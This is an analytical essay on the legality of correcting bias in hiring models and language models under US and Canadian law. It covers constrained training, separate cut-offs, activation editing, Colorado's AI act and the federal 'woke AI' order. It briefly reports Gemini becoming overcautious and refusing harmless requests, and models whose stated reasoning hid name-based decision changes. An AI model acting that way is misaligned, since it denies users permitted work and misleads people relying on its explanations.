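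The federal government takes a stricter view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that Justice Department lawyers wrote for the EEOC, treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The lawyers rely on *Ricci* but don't discuss the passage in which the *Ricci* majority let employers consider race when designing a test, which makes the opinion less persuasive for corrections made before anyone applies. The opinion also doesn't bind the courts, as the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) points out. It could still discourage employers from looking for faults. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how it complicates their decisions about whether to keep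 testing for bias.

The opinion would also make it harder for people from B to challenge the uncorrected model. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that selection procedures are related to the job, and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. The faulty input probably has some connection, since it works for A. According to Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied on July 1 that this standard contradicts Title VII and would let employers use AI tools without validating them. Their reading is closer to the statute, which requires the employer to justify the practice, so B's applicants would still have a reasonable case in court.

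People from B would have a stronger claim in Canada, where the employer must show that the input is reasonably necessary. Even after the employer removes the input, they could ask the employer to justify whatever causes the remaining gap between 45 and 35. The five people from A would struggle to show discrimination, because the new model applies the same standard to them and they have lost only the benefit of an error.

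### Training under a fairness constraint

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its predictions as accurate as possible. A developer can add a penalty for unequal results, so that training minimises:

L(θ) + λ × |qA(θ) − qB(θ)|

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, L(θ) is its average error on the training records, and qA(θ) and qB(θ) are the proportions it selects from each group. The developer chooses λ. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it narrows the gap between selection rates but reduces accuracy. Selection rates change only when somebody crosses the cut-off, which makes them awkward to optimise, so developers often penalise a smoother quantity, such as the correlation between people's scores and their group. Calculating the penalty during training requires knowing each person's group, but the finished model scores new applicants without that information.

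Lipton and colleagues examined whether such a model avoids treating people differently by group. They simulated 2,000 job applicants among whom the men had more work experience and the women had longer hair. The constrained model brought men's and women's hiring rates close together by rewarding long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short.

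They then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An ordinary model trained on these records selected women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and a constrained model raised this to 77.6%. In the half of the data kept for testing, the constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections. Five of the 43 were women whose other characteristics resembled the men's.

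*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) raises a further objection to this kind of result. The constraint favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who wanted to enter machine learning would be worse off, and the correction could reinforce the gender divide between these fields.

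Separate cut-offs for men and women did better in the same experiment, reaching 78.3% with no loss of accuracy compared with the constrained model, and nearly 100% with a loss of less than 1%. Lipton and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. Once a developer has fixed how many people to select from each group, it is most accurate to select those with the highest predicted chance of success in each. A constrained model can match that accuracy only by selecting the same people. The proof assumes that the developer knows those chances, which is rarely true when the records are biased.

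The experiments used a single early method, which raised the ratio between the groups' rates from 49% to 84% on one public dataset but lowered it from 31% to 29% on another. More recent evidence strengthens the underlying concern. The other inputs predicted sex only slightly better than chance in the admissions data, but the clues were much stronger in the income data that Ceccon and colleagues tested in 2025 and in the résumés that Tan and colleagues tested in 2026. When the clues are that strong, a constrained model can come close to reproducing separate cut-offs. The model will then reject fewer women by mistake, but the developer can less credibly claim that it ignores group membership.

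American law on constrained training is unsettled. Kim reports that some scholars consider the method the ideal compromise because race affects the model's design but not its individual predictions. She is more cautious, since a designer can build a discriminatory model that never takes anyone's race as an input. Ho and Xiang doubt that a public agency could show that the method is narrowly tailored when it sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily. A constraint aimed at equal error rates is probably easier to defend than one aimed at equal selection rates, because an employer can connect error rates to job performance.

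In the interview example, the constraint gives B only one more interview than removing the faulty input, yet it carries much more risk. With 36 interviews, B just passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer's records show that it raised λ only until the ratio reached 0.80, people from A could use them to argue that the employer was aiming for a number. The Office of Legal Counsel calls adjusting a workforce until it reaches a racial target "the hallmark of a quota".

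The totals of 44 and 36 can also hide how many individual results changed. Suppose eight people from A lose interviews and two gain them, while eight people from B gain interviews and two lose them. The eight from A could say that the employer designed the model to select fewer people from their group. The employer could point to the two from A who gained interviews and to the single formula it applies to everyone, but neither answer would help much if the employer had set out to reach a particular ratio.

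The two people from B have an unusual complaint, because a correction meant to help their group kept them from getting an interview. If B's members are women, they could argue that the model scored them lower for resembling men. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the US Supreme Court treated penalising a woman for being insufficiently feminine as sex discrimination. That case concerned the opinions of partners in an accounting firm, so it is only an analogy for a statistical pattern that nobody chose.

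In Canada, the employer could probably defend the constraint as a special program against claims by the eight people from A, if it had recorded the constraint's purpose and had evidence that B is disadvantaged. This defence would be weaker against the two from B, who experience the disadvantage the program addresses. They would still have to connect their rejection to a protected characteristic, which they might do by showing that the model penalised women with typically male work histories. The employer should therefore check who loses under the constraint as well as how many people each group gains.

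### Giving the finished model the group label

A model given each person's group can weight the same input differently for different groups. In the cancer study by Zink and colleagues, family history was informative for White participants but not for Black participants. The employer could keep its faulty input and have the model give it less weight for people from B. This might produce the same 45 and 35 interviews as removing the input, while keeping useful information about people from A.

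Ho and Xiang explain the benefit by imagining every possible model on a graph of accuracy against fairness. A developer whose model is on the outer edge can improve one only by giving up some of the other. A model that ignores group membership often lies inside that edge, so a group-aware model could be both fairer and more accurate. Ho and Xiang argue that narrow tailoring should favour models on the edge.

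American courts have not readily accepted accuracy as a justification for treating people according to group averages. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into its pension plan because women lived about five years longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled for the women, since Title VII protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man. By the same reasoning, an applicant from group A could object that the employer scored her using an average for her group, even if that average was accurate.

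Kim argues that using a label should be lawful if it only changes the weight of other inputs and does not consistently favour one group. In her example, one culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and another steers them towards finance, so a model that valued finance degrees equally for everyone would overlook the best candidates from the first culture. The argument has merit, but an employer who relied on it after *SFFA* would be taking a considerable risk. A clinic that uses race to improve a diagnosis has a better case if it can screen everyone who needs screening, though a public hospital might still face strict scrutiny.

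Canadian law is more open to group labels. An employer could rely on *Meiorin* and *Ewert* to argue that discounting the faulty input for B is part of its duty not to discriminate. This argument depends on the label making predictions about B more accurate. If the label lowered B's scores because B's members had performed worse on average, people from B could complain that the employer was judging them by their group, and the employer would have to justify the practice.

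### Separate cut-offs and the ban on adjusting scores

With separate cut-offs, the employer leaves everyone's score unchanged and interviews the 40 highest scorers from each group. Ten people from B gain interviews, and the ten lowest-scoring people among A's original 50 lose them. Nobody from B loses an interview, and the order within each group stays the same. Lipton and colleagues prefer the method for these reasons, and because policymakers can see exactly what it does. This openness is a legal weakness in the United States, because each of the ten people from A who lost an interview can show that an applicant from B with a lower score got one.

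Under the U.S. Code (2011), an employer may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991, after state employment agencies had reported scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's racial group, so that a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same number of correct answers could receive different results. The ban has no exception for accurate adjustments or for those meant to help a disadvantaged group.

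Title VII does not define "test", so it is unclear whether a model that reads résumés is one. Kim suggests that it may not be if it relies on a person's history and does not measure their responses to assigned tasks. The Code of Federal Regulations (1978) offers some support. It refers to "tests and other selection procedures", which implies that some selection procedures are not tests, and Congress used the narrower word in 1991. The title of EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on hiring software that the agency has since taken down, also referred to algorithms used in "employment selection procedures".

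The opposing argument is that a résumé model functions as a test. It scores and ranks applicants and rejects those below a cut-off, so adding points for race has the same effect whether the score came from an exam or a résumé. Employers may also want to call their models tests because Title VII allows employment tests that are not "designed, intended or used to discriminate", as *Statement of Carol Miaskoff, EEOC Office of Legal Counsel* (Miaskoff, 2007) explains. An employer that invoked this protection would find it awkward to deny that the ban applied. A model that scores a coding exercise, a game or a recorded interview measures responses to a task, so it is almost certainly covered by the ban.

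Even if the employer won the argument about résumés, separate cut-offs by race would still be disparate treatment under Title VII's general prohibition, and the employer would need to defend them as voluntary affirmative action under *Weber* and *Johnson*. Those decisions still stand, but on June 30, 2026, the EEOC rescinded its guidance on such plans. The guidance's stated purpose had been to protect employers that adopted them. A plan that required equal interview numbers indefinitely would probably fail even under *Weber*, because the plan upheld there was temporary.

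It is harder to say whether the ban also covers constrained training. An employer that builds a constrained model before anyone applies has no earlier results to alter, but one that rescores existing applicants to change the balance between groups comes much closer to what Congress prohibited. The employer's motive may also matter. In a 2001 case about promotions in Chicago's fire department, a federal appeals court let the city treat similar exam scores as ties, but said doing so to make Black candidates' scores look higher would be unlawful.

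Canada has no equivalent ban. The employer could defend the 40 and 40 as a special program, and the ten people from A would probably lose if B is disadvantaged in that line of work and the cut-offs are a rational way to improve its chances. *Horne* went further and allowed a job posting that excluded men altogether. The ten would have a better case if B had no real disadvantage in the field, or if the employer kept the lower cut-off for years after the gap in opportunities had closed. A disadvantaged group left out of the program could also complain if the new cut-offs meant fewer interviews for its members.

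| Correction | United States | Canada | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing or adding data | Probably lawful (inference) | Probably lawful, sometimes required (inference) | The new records are no more accurate than the old ones |
| Changing the prediction target | Probably lawful (inference) | Probably lawful, sometimes required (inference) | Only the effect on a group explains the new target |
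| Dropping an input (45 and 35) | Probably lawful if the input is faulty (inference) | Required if the input causes an adverse effect and isn't reasonably necessary (settled test, untested for models) | The input was accurate |
| Constrained training (44 and 36) | Uncertain | Probably lawful (inference) | The developer tunes the model to a fixed ratio, or the constraint harms members of the group it should help |
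| Group label at prediction | Unlawful for race or sex in credit scores (settled); risky in hiring and uncertain in medicine (inference) | Probably lawful if it improves accuracy for a disadvantaged group (inference) | The label lowers that group's scores |
| Separate cut-offs (40 and 40) | Unlawful by race or sex for employment tests (settled); very probably unlawful by race for other hiring scores (inference) | Lawful as part of a valid special program (settled principle, untested for models) | In Canada, the group is not disadvantaged in the relevant field |

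## What changes when the corrected output is text or an image?

Instead of building a screening model, the employer with 200 applicants could send the résumés to a large language model, the kind of general-purpose system that runs chatbots, and ask it whom to interview. The developer has probably already corrected that model for bias, without knowing that anyone would use it for hiring. The same model also writes essays and answers history questions, and related systems draw pictures. One correction can therefore affect both a job application and a drawing of a Viking, which discrimination law treats very differently.

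### Decisions about people

Discrimination law mainly covers work, credit, housing and services. An employer that ranks applicants with a language model has to comply with Title VII or a Canadian human rights statute, just as it would if a manager ranked them. But if a student asks the same model for an essay on early computing, and the developer's bias correction makes it exaggerate women's role in the field, no one has lost a job, a loan or a home because of the error, so there is no obvious discrimination claim.

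Pictures and text come under the law when they are part of a regulated transaction. US law prohibits job and housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court let Black home-seekers sue the newspaper over years of housing advertisements whose models were almost all white. A landlord who illustrated listings with AI-generated tenants of one race could face a similar claim. Such a claim is less likely if the developer steers its image model towards showing a range of people.

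The image may also be the service a customer is seeking. Suppose an image generator draws Black families on request but refuses to draw white ones. Canadian human rights statutes cover services offered to the public, so a white customer could complain that the tool serves her less well because of her race. The provider could reply that it would refuse a Black customer who made the same request, but this is a weak defence to a claim of adverse-effect discrimination, since people mostly want pictures of families like their own. In the United States, the federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, so she would probably have to rely on section 1981 and prove intentional discrimination. Both the Canadian and the US arguments are inferences from general rules.

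### Who is liable for the developer's correction?

Judge Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has gone further, barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 1, 2026.

The law is less clear on when the developer is also liable. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that this should depend on who holds the power to decide. On this view, a vendor whose software rejects applicants before anyone at the employer opens their files is the employer's agent under Title VII. A company that sells spreadsheet software is not, even if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40. Chang would also treat a vendor as an agent if it only recommends candidates but recruiters almost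 never overrule it. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download and run is not an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to them.

Many employers would instead rent a model that runs on the developer's computers and write their own hiring instructions. Chang discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in which a journalist questioned ChatGPT and soon recognised that its answer was false. In Chang's view, the journalist remained the decision-maker. A recruiter who weighs a model's advice is in a similar position, but an employer that automatically rejects everyone the model turns down has handed the decision to the model. The developer could still argue that it never agreed to screen applicants for an employer it may not know exists. This is a good argument, and it distinguishes the developer from Workday, which sells software for hiring. The employer will therefore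 often be the only realistic defendant, though its contract may let it recover some of the cost.

The employer may not know that the developer's correction favours one group. That could help it in a US disparate-treatment case, where the claimant has to prove intent. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims against Workday because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. She had also asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that rejected graduates of historically Black colleges, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. An employer that kept using the model after learning that it favoured one group would be in a much worse position than one that had just found out. In Canada, ignorance is no defence, because a claimant does not have to prove intent.

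### How developers correct general-purpose models

In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones more often. If the raters tend to prefer answers that avoid stereotypes, the model learns to avoid stereotypes, even in tasks the raters never saw. Because nobody has to write a rule about hiring, the developer may not know how the training has changed the way the model assesses résumés.

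A system instruction is text that the developer or employer places ahead of the user's request, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. It costs little, and employers can write their own. But an instruction to favour Black applicants would be direct proof of disparate treatment, whereas preference training leaves no comparable sentence for a claimant to quote.

Software can also rewrite a request before the model receives it. For example, if someone asks for a picture of doctors, the software might change the request to specify several ethnic backgrounds without the person knowing.

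A developer can also edit the model's internal activity. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks describe how they did this. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for otherwise similar texts about white people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction linked to race. They then changed the model's activity as it read each résumé:

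v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, v′ is the edited one, and u is the race direction, scaled to length one. v·u measures how far v points in that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 3 and 1, for example, the edit would set v·u to 2 for every résumé. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

Legally, this edit resembles removing an applicant's name. The developer needs race labels to find the direction, but the finished model handles every résumé the same way and gives no group a bonus. The edit is probably one of the easier corrections to defend in the United States. It may not be enough in Canada, because a model that can't detect race can still rely on an input that mismeasures group B.

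### Corrections that ignore facts

A developer can apply a correction too widely, as Google did with its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo (2024) reported that in February 2024, within three weeks of getting a new image feature, Gemini was producing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refusing to draw white people. Google then stopped it from generating images of people.

Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players would not see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not specify whether the tuning involved training, instructions or rewritten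 requests.

A request for a picture of unnamed football players has no single correct answer, so showing only white players would also be a choice. Google's aim was reasonable for that request, but the same correction made pictures of German soldiers in 1943 inaccurate, because those have to fit the historical record.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell such cases apart, using eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. In one question, the right answer is that a clothing store with a no-hats rule might refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap but not a hijab, because Title VII requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion.

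The researchers calculated two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers, divided by that same number plus the number of times the model wrongly treats groups differently in the second half.

A model that got 600 of the 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly distinguished between groups in 200 of the others would score 0.60 and 0.75.

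Wang and colleagues tested ten models. The two that did best on older fairness tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. The gap is less surprising because 32 of the 37 older tests they reviewed rewarded models for treating groups alike. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers gave three of the larger models instructions meant to reduce bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

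Four of the eight sets depend on values as well as facts, so their results are easier to dispute. One set covers whether more should be done to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and "Black Americans" is scored as the right answer for management analysts. An employer that preferred Black candidates because of that answer could often defend itself in Canada but would be taking a risk in the United States. The legal questions are more objective, but they cover only US law as of the end of 2024.

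A newer study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), offers a more optimistic explanation. It hypothesises that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. When the researchers separated the two steps, results improved significantly across four benchmarks and ten models. If the explanation is right, developers could fix part of the problem without retraining the models.

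These errors have legal consequences when someone acts on the answer. In 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled against the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch, which had rejected a Muslim applicant because her headscarf broke its dress code. If a manager asked a model about a similar applicant and it advised treating all headwear alike, the advice would sound fair, but the employer could break the law by following it.

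### Testing corrections in hiring

In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, and changed only the person's demographic details. Telling the model that it was really important to ignore race, gender and age seemed to be an effective remedy for bias. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because later models behaved differently when researchers made the task more realistic.

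Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from information technology and varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They tried four anti-bias instructions and averaged the results. In a simple test, the race gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose to 11 points. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was between 6 and 9 points.

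Every significant gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but removing it made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the race gap, but the gap returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. An employer therefore can't use a model's explanations to show that it is fair, and a rejected applicant can't expect to find proof of discrimination in them. Both need tests that change the name and compare the results.

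Editing the models' internal activity worked much better than instructions. It cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model has to rely on the model's developer to make it. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions, which real employers would normally supply.

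In the newest large audit, which covers models released up to April 2026, Gao and colleagues also compared male and female names on 13 models. The 2023 model favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the 12 later ones favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of training methods maturing towards neutrality, but other recent models still showed gaps. GLM-5.1, for example, favoured Black-sounding names by 1.60 points. The audit also used short profiles without a description of the company's culture, so a model that passed it might still show a gap in realistic use.

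A small average gap can also hide many individual differences. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, gave the two applications different decisions in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs. The gap of 3.01 points implies that only the applicant with the Black-sounding name advanced in about 2,180 of those pairs, and only the applicant with the white-sounding name in about 1,460. Some of these differences may reflect particular names more than race. But a developer could bring the average gap to zero while many people's results still depended on their names, and discrimination law protects each of them.

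### When a correction overshoots or fails

Suppose groups A and B are equally qualified, and the employer's language model picks 35 of 100 applicants from A and 45 of 100 from B. A's selection rate is 0.78 times B's, which fails the four-fifths rule. Unlike in the earlier example, people from A could therefore claim disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The gap could be due to chance with 200 applicants, but the same gap in rates could not be with thousands.

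The defences in *Weber* and *Ricci* would not help this employer. If the tilt is a side effect of a developer's training, the employer had no plan to open up segregated jobs and weighed no evidence of likely liability. A correction meant to prevent discrimination would then have given people from A a claim they did not have before.

The Canadian defences also depend on purpose. A bank that did not know about a tilt can hardly have designed it as a special program under section 16 of the Canadian Human Rights Act. Preference training meant to stop a chatbot from repeating stereotypes is not a program to improve anyone's job prospects. The bank could keep the tilt as a special program, but it would need evidence that B is disadvantaged in that line of work and a reason to think an unplanned preference of unknown size would help.

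An instruction to ignore race is not a preference, so an employer needs no special defence for it if it works. If it fails, the employer is still exposed to an adverse-effect claim and will find it harder to call the instruction an ameliorative program. In 2023, an organisation could reasonably have believed that a well-worded instruction would be enough. Since Karvonen and Marks published their results in 2025, organisations have had less reason to expect an untested instruction to help, which matters particularly under provincial or territorial laws that require a program to be likely to succeed.

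### The US order on neutral AI

The US government has also used its purchasing power to discourage some corrections. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

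The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts AI. Its definition of DEI includes discriminating by race or sex, suppressing facts about race or sex, and "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". One of its examples is a model, apparently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

The order governs purchasing and gives private individuals no right to sue. It applies to pictures and essays that discrimination law mostly does not cover, but only when an agency buys the model. A vendor that breaks the contract and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

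The implementing guidance relies mainly on disclosure. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of the model's training and risks, and to give users a way to report biased outputs. An agency that needs more can ask about system instructions, filters, later training and the results of bias tests. Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits the order's words "such as DEI". The order's binding rules cover only language models, but he told agencies to use the guidance for image generators where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

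Supporters present these rules as a matter of accuracy and trust. The Department of Energy (2026), in a letter on its own purchasing, says the aim is to keep government AI neutral and nonpartisan. The Gemini pictures are a good example of the problem, and a government, like any customer, has an interest in tools that get facts right. On factual questions, the order partly agrees with the work of Wang and colleagues, who criticise colour-blind fairness. A model that denied a real difference between groups to seem fair would fail by either standard.

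The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft contract clause in March 2026 and a revised one on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Critics mainly object that neutrality is vague. The privacy group EPIC and its allies warn that officials could judge models by their own undefined benchmarks and press developers to serve an administration's political aims. CGP (2026), a coalition of contractors, points out that companies that build products on someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

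The objection about vagueness is strong because the order's principles can conflict. Gao and colleagues describe a field experiment at 108 large American companies in which white-sounding names raised applicants' callback rate by 1.6 percentage points. A truthful model should report this to anyone who asks about hiring discrimination. But the order also counts incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI, and neither the order nor the guidance explains how a model can discuss them acceptably.

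The order does not prohibit all bias correction. A developer that removed a model's preference for some applicants' names would be reducing race discrimination, which the order condemns. An instruction to vary the people in generic pictures is more doubtful because it deliberately changes racial representation. The developer could still argue that disclosing the instruction to users satisfies the neutrality principle.

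Disclosure could be awkward for vendors that sell to both governments. Canadian departments must publish the steps they took to reduce bias in the systems they use for administrative decisions. Under Vought's guidance, a US agency can ask a vendor about changes it made to comply with another government's rules. A vendor could offer both governments the same corrected model, but it might have to show the US agency that the correction does not distort facts or favour a group.

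## May a government require bias correction, or exempt it from discrimination law?

The federal order on neutral AI affects only the models that US agencies buy. Colorado went further in 2024, becoming the first state to pass a broad law on bias in private companies' AI systems. The law required companies to guard against discrimination but exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department argued in court that both the duty and the exemption were unconstitutional. Colorado has since replaced the law, and no court has ruled on these arguments. Any other state that tries to require or protect bias correction will probably face them.

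### What Colorado required in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers of these systems and companies that used them had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another listed characteristic.

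Most of the specific duties were procedural. A company that used a system had to run a risk-management program, assess the system every year and check that it was not causing discrimination. A developer had to tell its customers how it had tested for discrimination and what it had done to reduce the risk. Companies that followed these rules were presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the state's Attorney General could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

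A correction could trigger a new assessment. The act required one within 90 days of any deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. If the employer with 200 applicants raised every group B applicant's score, it would create such a risk for group A.

The act also listed uses that did not count as algorithmic discrimination. A company could use a system for the "sole purpose" of testing it for bias, or solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

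Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024). Legislators later postponed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

### The two discrimination claims

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists claims based on free speech, due process, equal protection and the Constitution's limits on state regulation of interstate commerce. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. This was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias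 Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

The Justice Department (2026) argued under the Equal Protection Clause that Colorado compelled discrimination by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and authorised discrimination by exempting efforts to promote diversity.

The department's complaint bases the first claim on incentives. Companies have to monitor their systems' results and correct risks before any court has found a violation. The complaint argues that some disparities are inevitable, so companies that fear liability will adjust their systems to remove them, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this theory, an employer whose hiring model picked 50 people from group A and 30 from group B for interviews would recalibrate it until the numbers were close. Some people from group A would then lose interviews because of their group,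 and the state would be responsible.

Colorado has not answered these claims in court. Weiser's office declined to comment on xAI's complaint, HR Dive reported, and the parties agreed to pause the case on the day the Justice Department joined it. The state's likely defence therefore has to be inferred from the wording of the act and earlier cases.

### Does a duty to prevent bias force employers to balance groups?

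Colorado's best answer to the first claim is that the duty covers only "unlawful" disparate impact. Disparate impact is generally lawful if the practice that causes it is justified, so the duty does not require equal results. The employer could remove the input that mismeasures B, which would change the interviews to 45 and 35. If the remaining gap came from a genuine job requirement, and no better alternative existed, the gap would be lawful and the employer would have no duty to prevent it.

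The act's definition also protected both groups. Title VII forbids the employer to add points for race until each group gets 40 interviews, so adding them would have been "unlawful differential treatment" under Colorado's act. The act therefore prohibited much of the balancing that the Justice Department said it required.

This defence depends on reading "unlawful" as unlawful under some other statute, which is the natural reading but not one the act stated. The act's list of characteristics included limited proficiency in English, which many discrimination statutes do not mention, so a challenger could argue that Colorado had created a new and wider prohibition. A later bill in the Colorado General Assembly, led by two of the act's original sponsors, would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing discrimination law. The bill's supporters could call this a clarification,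 but xAI could cite it as evidence that the original definition was unclear, to support its separate claim that the act was too vague.

Even on the narrower reading, the Justice Department is right that companies respond to the risk of being sued. Proving that every input is related to the job takes an employer more time and money than measuring a gap in selection rates. Facing penalties, an employer might adjust its model until B got 36 interviews, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule, without checking whether the change made the model's assessments more accurate. Justice Scalia made a similar objection to Title VII in *Ricci*. The Supreme Court accepted part of it in *Inclusive Communities*, where Justice Kennedy wrote that basing liability on a statistical disparity alone might raise serious constitutional questions. Weiser would have raised those questions if he had treated every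 disparity as a violation.

Colorado's duty would also have put many employers in a difficult position under *Ricci*. The 2024 act required an employer to respond to a reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under *Ricci*, an employer can take a race-based step to avoid liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. Many employers would have had enough evidence to trigger the Colorado duty but not enough to justify a race-based step. They could have complied with both rules only by using neutral corrections, such as replacing an input or changing what the model predicts.

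Neutral corrections are often available, but not always. The colorectal cancer model described earlier became more accurate for Black patients when it took race into account. A private hospital using a similar model might have found no neutral change that worked equally well. Presumably "reasonable care" would not have required the hospital to break federal law, so the hospital could instead have warned doctors about the error, limited its use of the model or stopped using it. These options have significant drawbacks, but none requires the hospital to prefer patients of one race.

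The first claim is hard to win as an attack on the whole act because companies had neutral ways to comply. A plaintiff who asks a court to strike down a statute before anyone has enforced it normally has to show that the statute has no valid applications. Here, many companies could have complied by testing their systems and repairing faulty ones. The claim would also threaten Title VII, which puts similar pressure on employers to watch their results by race. The Supreme Court has never held that this pressure is enough to make a disparate-impact law unconstitutional.

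### Does widening a pool discriminate against anyone?

The Justice Department called the exemption an "explicit carveout for discriminatory algorithms" when it announced its second claim. This description omits the requirement that a model be used solely to expand a pool, which limited the exemption considerably. A model that chooses among people who have already applied does not meet that requirement, so an employer that set separate cut-offs for A and B could not have relied on the exemption.

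Suppose the employer has already removed the faulty input and then advertises more widely, attracting 50 more applicants from B with the same range of scores as the first 100. There are still 80 interview places, so the cut-off rises for everyone. If both groups' selection rates fall by the same proportion, A gets about 37 interviews and B about 43. A had 45 before the wider advertising, so it loses about 8, more than it lost when the employer removed the input.

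The employer has still not judged any applicant by group. A's members lost those eight interviews because they faced more competition, and under *Duffy v. Wolle* added competition is not a legal harm. But widening the pool has not made the model fairer to individuals in B, who are still selected at about 0.78 times A's rate.

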